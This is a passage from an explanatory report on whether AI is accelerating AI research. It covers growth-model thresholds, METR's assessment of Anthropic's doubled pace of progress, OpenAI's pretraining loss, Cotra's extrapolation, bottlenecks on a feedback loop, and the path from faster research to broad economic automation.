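| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |

In the top row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that $A$ becomes infinite after five years and four months. That can't happen in reality, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop its growth first.

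*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a whole economy. Progress in one field of research can help another, as better chips help software, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if every sector automates equally.

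That threshold is low. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does 27% of all work without a person by 2030, and growth doesn't explode because the model leaves out the feedback loop. But crossing the threshold doesn't mean that growth explodes soon. If $\lambda$ exceeded $\beta$ by only 0.01 in the example above, each doubling would be less than 1% shorter than the one before. The 13% figure also depends on estimates of diminishing returns from past research, which was done by people.

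Tadepalli tests the condition for AI software alone and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI could do only half the tasks, the rest would limit research output, and under the paper's assumptions even unlimited AI labour would raise it about sixfold at most. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. However, a company whose chips could run only a few automated researchers would fall far short of that limit.

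Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, and that return has to exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli varied all the inputs in simulations, the loop accelerated in 49% of them. Even at the central estimate of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would eventually raise the pace by only about 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The loop never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

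### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

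METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

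METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times that level without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

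Outsiders cannot check much of this. They can compare the 1.9 figure with public scores, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it might help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

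In August, Anthropic publicly claimed less AI acceleration of its research than METR later found, though a company about to sell shares might want to exaggerate it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while one leading indicator in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

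The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely, which makes it stronger evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The assessment covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Lewis's objection to measuring speed with test scores also applies here, particularly because scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum.

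### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop: Anthropic may have been late to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale, and so got the same boost a year after OpenAI. The industry's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

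This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the baseline. METR suggests the gap may also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

If a one-time change in training caused the speed-up, Anthropic's pace should settle at its new level or fall back. If AI is speeding up AI research in a strong feedback loop, the pace should keep rising. A year of noisy scores is too little to tell which is happening. Even a steady pace would not rule out a contribution from AI, because ideas get harder to find, so maintaining a doubled pace takes more and more research labour.

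Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but thinks METR credits it with too much. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more of it. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computation}^{0.45}$$

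If both inputs rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the combined gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. This does not contradict METR's finding about training computation, because the computing power used for experiments is separate from that used to train the final model. If Tadepalli is right, the loop needs a growing supply of chips as well as better software, which limits how readily it can speed up.

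### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss, meaning the loss before any reinforcement learning, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain analysed the figures.

Loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. Perplexity, the exponential of loss, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after it. The curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 flattens as computation grows, so a sudden steepening needs an explanation.

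AI help with the research is one possible explanation for the steep fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary one, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and much more computing power within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. If this explanation is right, the steep fall came from a backlog of improvements and should not last.

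The loss record is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark indices, which show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on December 5, that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that predicts text much better might then gain less than expected when it works through a problem at length. This would explain the discrepancy, but would also make the sevenfold figure a poor measure of how much faster useful ability is growing.

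The figures are therefore weaker evidence for a feedback loop than METR's work at Anthropic, which tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. If both companies keep releasing their curves, the evidence could become stronger, because outsiders will be able to see whether the faster fall continues after any backlog is cleared.

### Cotra's extrapolation

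In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be getting through their work. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
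2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the new pace, the required increase in labour may now be about tenfold.
4. Better models will speed researchers up further, which will produce better models sooner. If that compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

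Cotra compares a tenfold increase here to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports can be unreliable, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

The second and third steps depend heavily on what share of the doubling AI caused. This table applies the first two steps to different values of that share, assuming that software and computation had each contributed half of earlier progress.

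| Overall pace that AI alone would explain | Software must improve | Labour must rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the whole doubling) | 3 times as fast | 9-fold |
| 1.7 times (80% of METR's increase) | 2.4 times as fast | 6-fold |
| 1.4 times (44% of METR's increase) | 1.8 times as fast | 3-fold |

A threefold gain would still be remarkable, but it would be much further from full automation than a tenfold gain, and faster coding alone could more easily explain it.

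The fourth step matters most for the date. Suppose Anthropic now makes a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, every six months. If each year's worth doubled the pace, the next would take three months and the one after it six weeks, so the whole series would fit inside a year. If each raised the pace by only 10%, ten of them would take a little over three years. If each took 10% longer than the last, ten would take eight years. These rates are invented, and METR's published results fit all of them, because nobody has yet observed more than one doubling. Cotra calls the one-year date "naive", and it is more useful as a warning about what compounding could do than as a forecast.

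### What could slow the loop

Computing power for experiments is the most serious limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. With Greenblatt's exponents and a fixed stock of chips, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 13 times as fast. If experiments are harder to replace with labour than that formula assumes, extra labour soon stops helping.

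Some economists had argued that labour could hardly speed up research unless computing power sped up too. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubling rules that out, because labour had accelerated and computation had not. This inference depends on research computation not having accelerated, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson agrees that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. He also worries that some algorithms may work only in very large models, so that researchers could not find them without ever larger training runs.

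Automated researchers might also be limited by how much work can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that the usual growth models let any number of researchers work at the same time. In practice, many experiments depend on the result of the previous one, so even a million researchers would have to wait for one to finish before starting the next. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but says the usual evidence for one is weaker than supporters of the idea assume.

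Research also takes judgment, and models were still weak at it when METR asked them to design tests. A program can check whether a new training recipe lowers loss, but it can't as easily check whether a question was worth asking or whether a surprising result will hold up in a larger model. More output doesn't make up for poor judgment. As Kwa argues, a large jump in the code that Anthropic's staff produce implies a much smaller jump in research, because when code takes little effort to write, people will try ideas they would once have dropped.

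Still, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop causes no further acceleration. If models needed another fifteen years of research at the old pace before they could do most jobs, the wait would fall to between five and seven and a half years.

### From faster research to an industrial revolution

Even if the loop is strong, the economy would still be a long way from a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes only about 10% of productivity growth to private research. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, private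 research accounts for 0.2 points of that, and making all private research ten times as productive would raise growth to 3.8%, which is a fast boom but well short of 30%.

Supporters of the loop can accept this arithmetic. They are not counting on AI to invent slightly better products for the rest of the economy. They expect it to invent AI that can do the rest of the economy's work, which is the broad automation that Epoch AI considers more valuable. For that to happen, each of the following has to be true:

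| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Fairly good: METR's assessment, although the share due to AI is disputed and mostly hidden |
| The speed-up grows as models improve | Mixed: one observed doubling, and a model in which the loop runs away in about half of simulations |
| Faster research supplies the abilities that models lack | Weak: METR measured well-specified tasks, and models improve later and less reliably at work that only people can judge |
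| Firms put the new models to wide use | Very little: people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026 |
| Wide use multiplies output | Economic theory, with no observed case |

The argument depends on the third step. If the loop improved only programming and mathematics, AI would become extraordinarily good at both, but the tasks it still did poorly would limit its effect on the economy. There is some reason to expect broader gains, since human judges have also seen models improve at freelance projects and office work. But nobody has shown that those gains sped up when Anthropic's research did. If scores on the Remote Labor Index or similar tests began to rise much faster for models from the companies with the fastest research, that would be the first direct evidence for the third step.

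Success at the third step would probably make the fourth easier. An AI system that could learn how a workplace runs the way a new employee does would spare firms much of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

Physical work adds a delay that no amount of software research removes. Suppose an AI system designed a robot that could do most manual jobs, and factories built the first million in a year. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion, which is less than a third of the number of people who work today. If it doubled every six months, it would take five. Machines that build machines could sustain such rates for a while, and output would be growing explosively well before there were a billion robots, but the construction of the factories would appear in national statistics years before that point.
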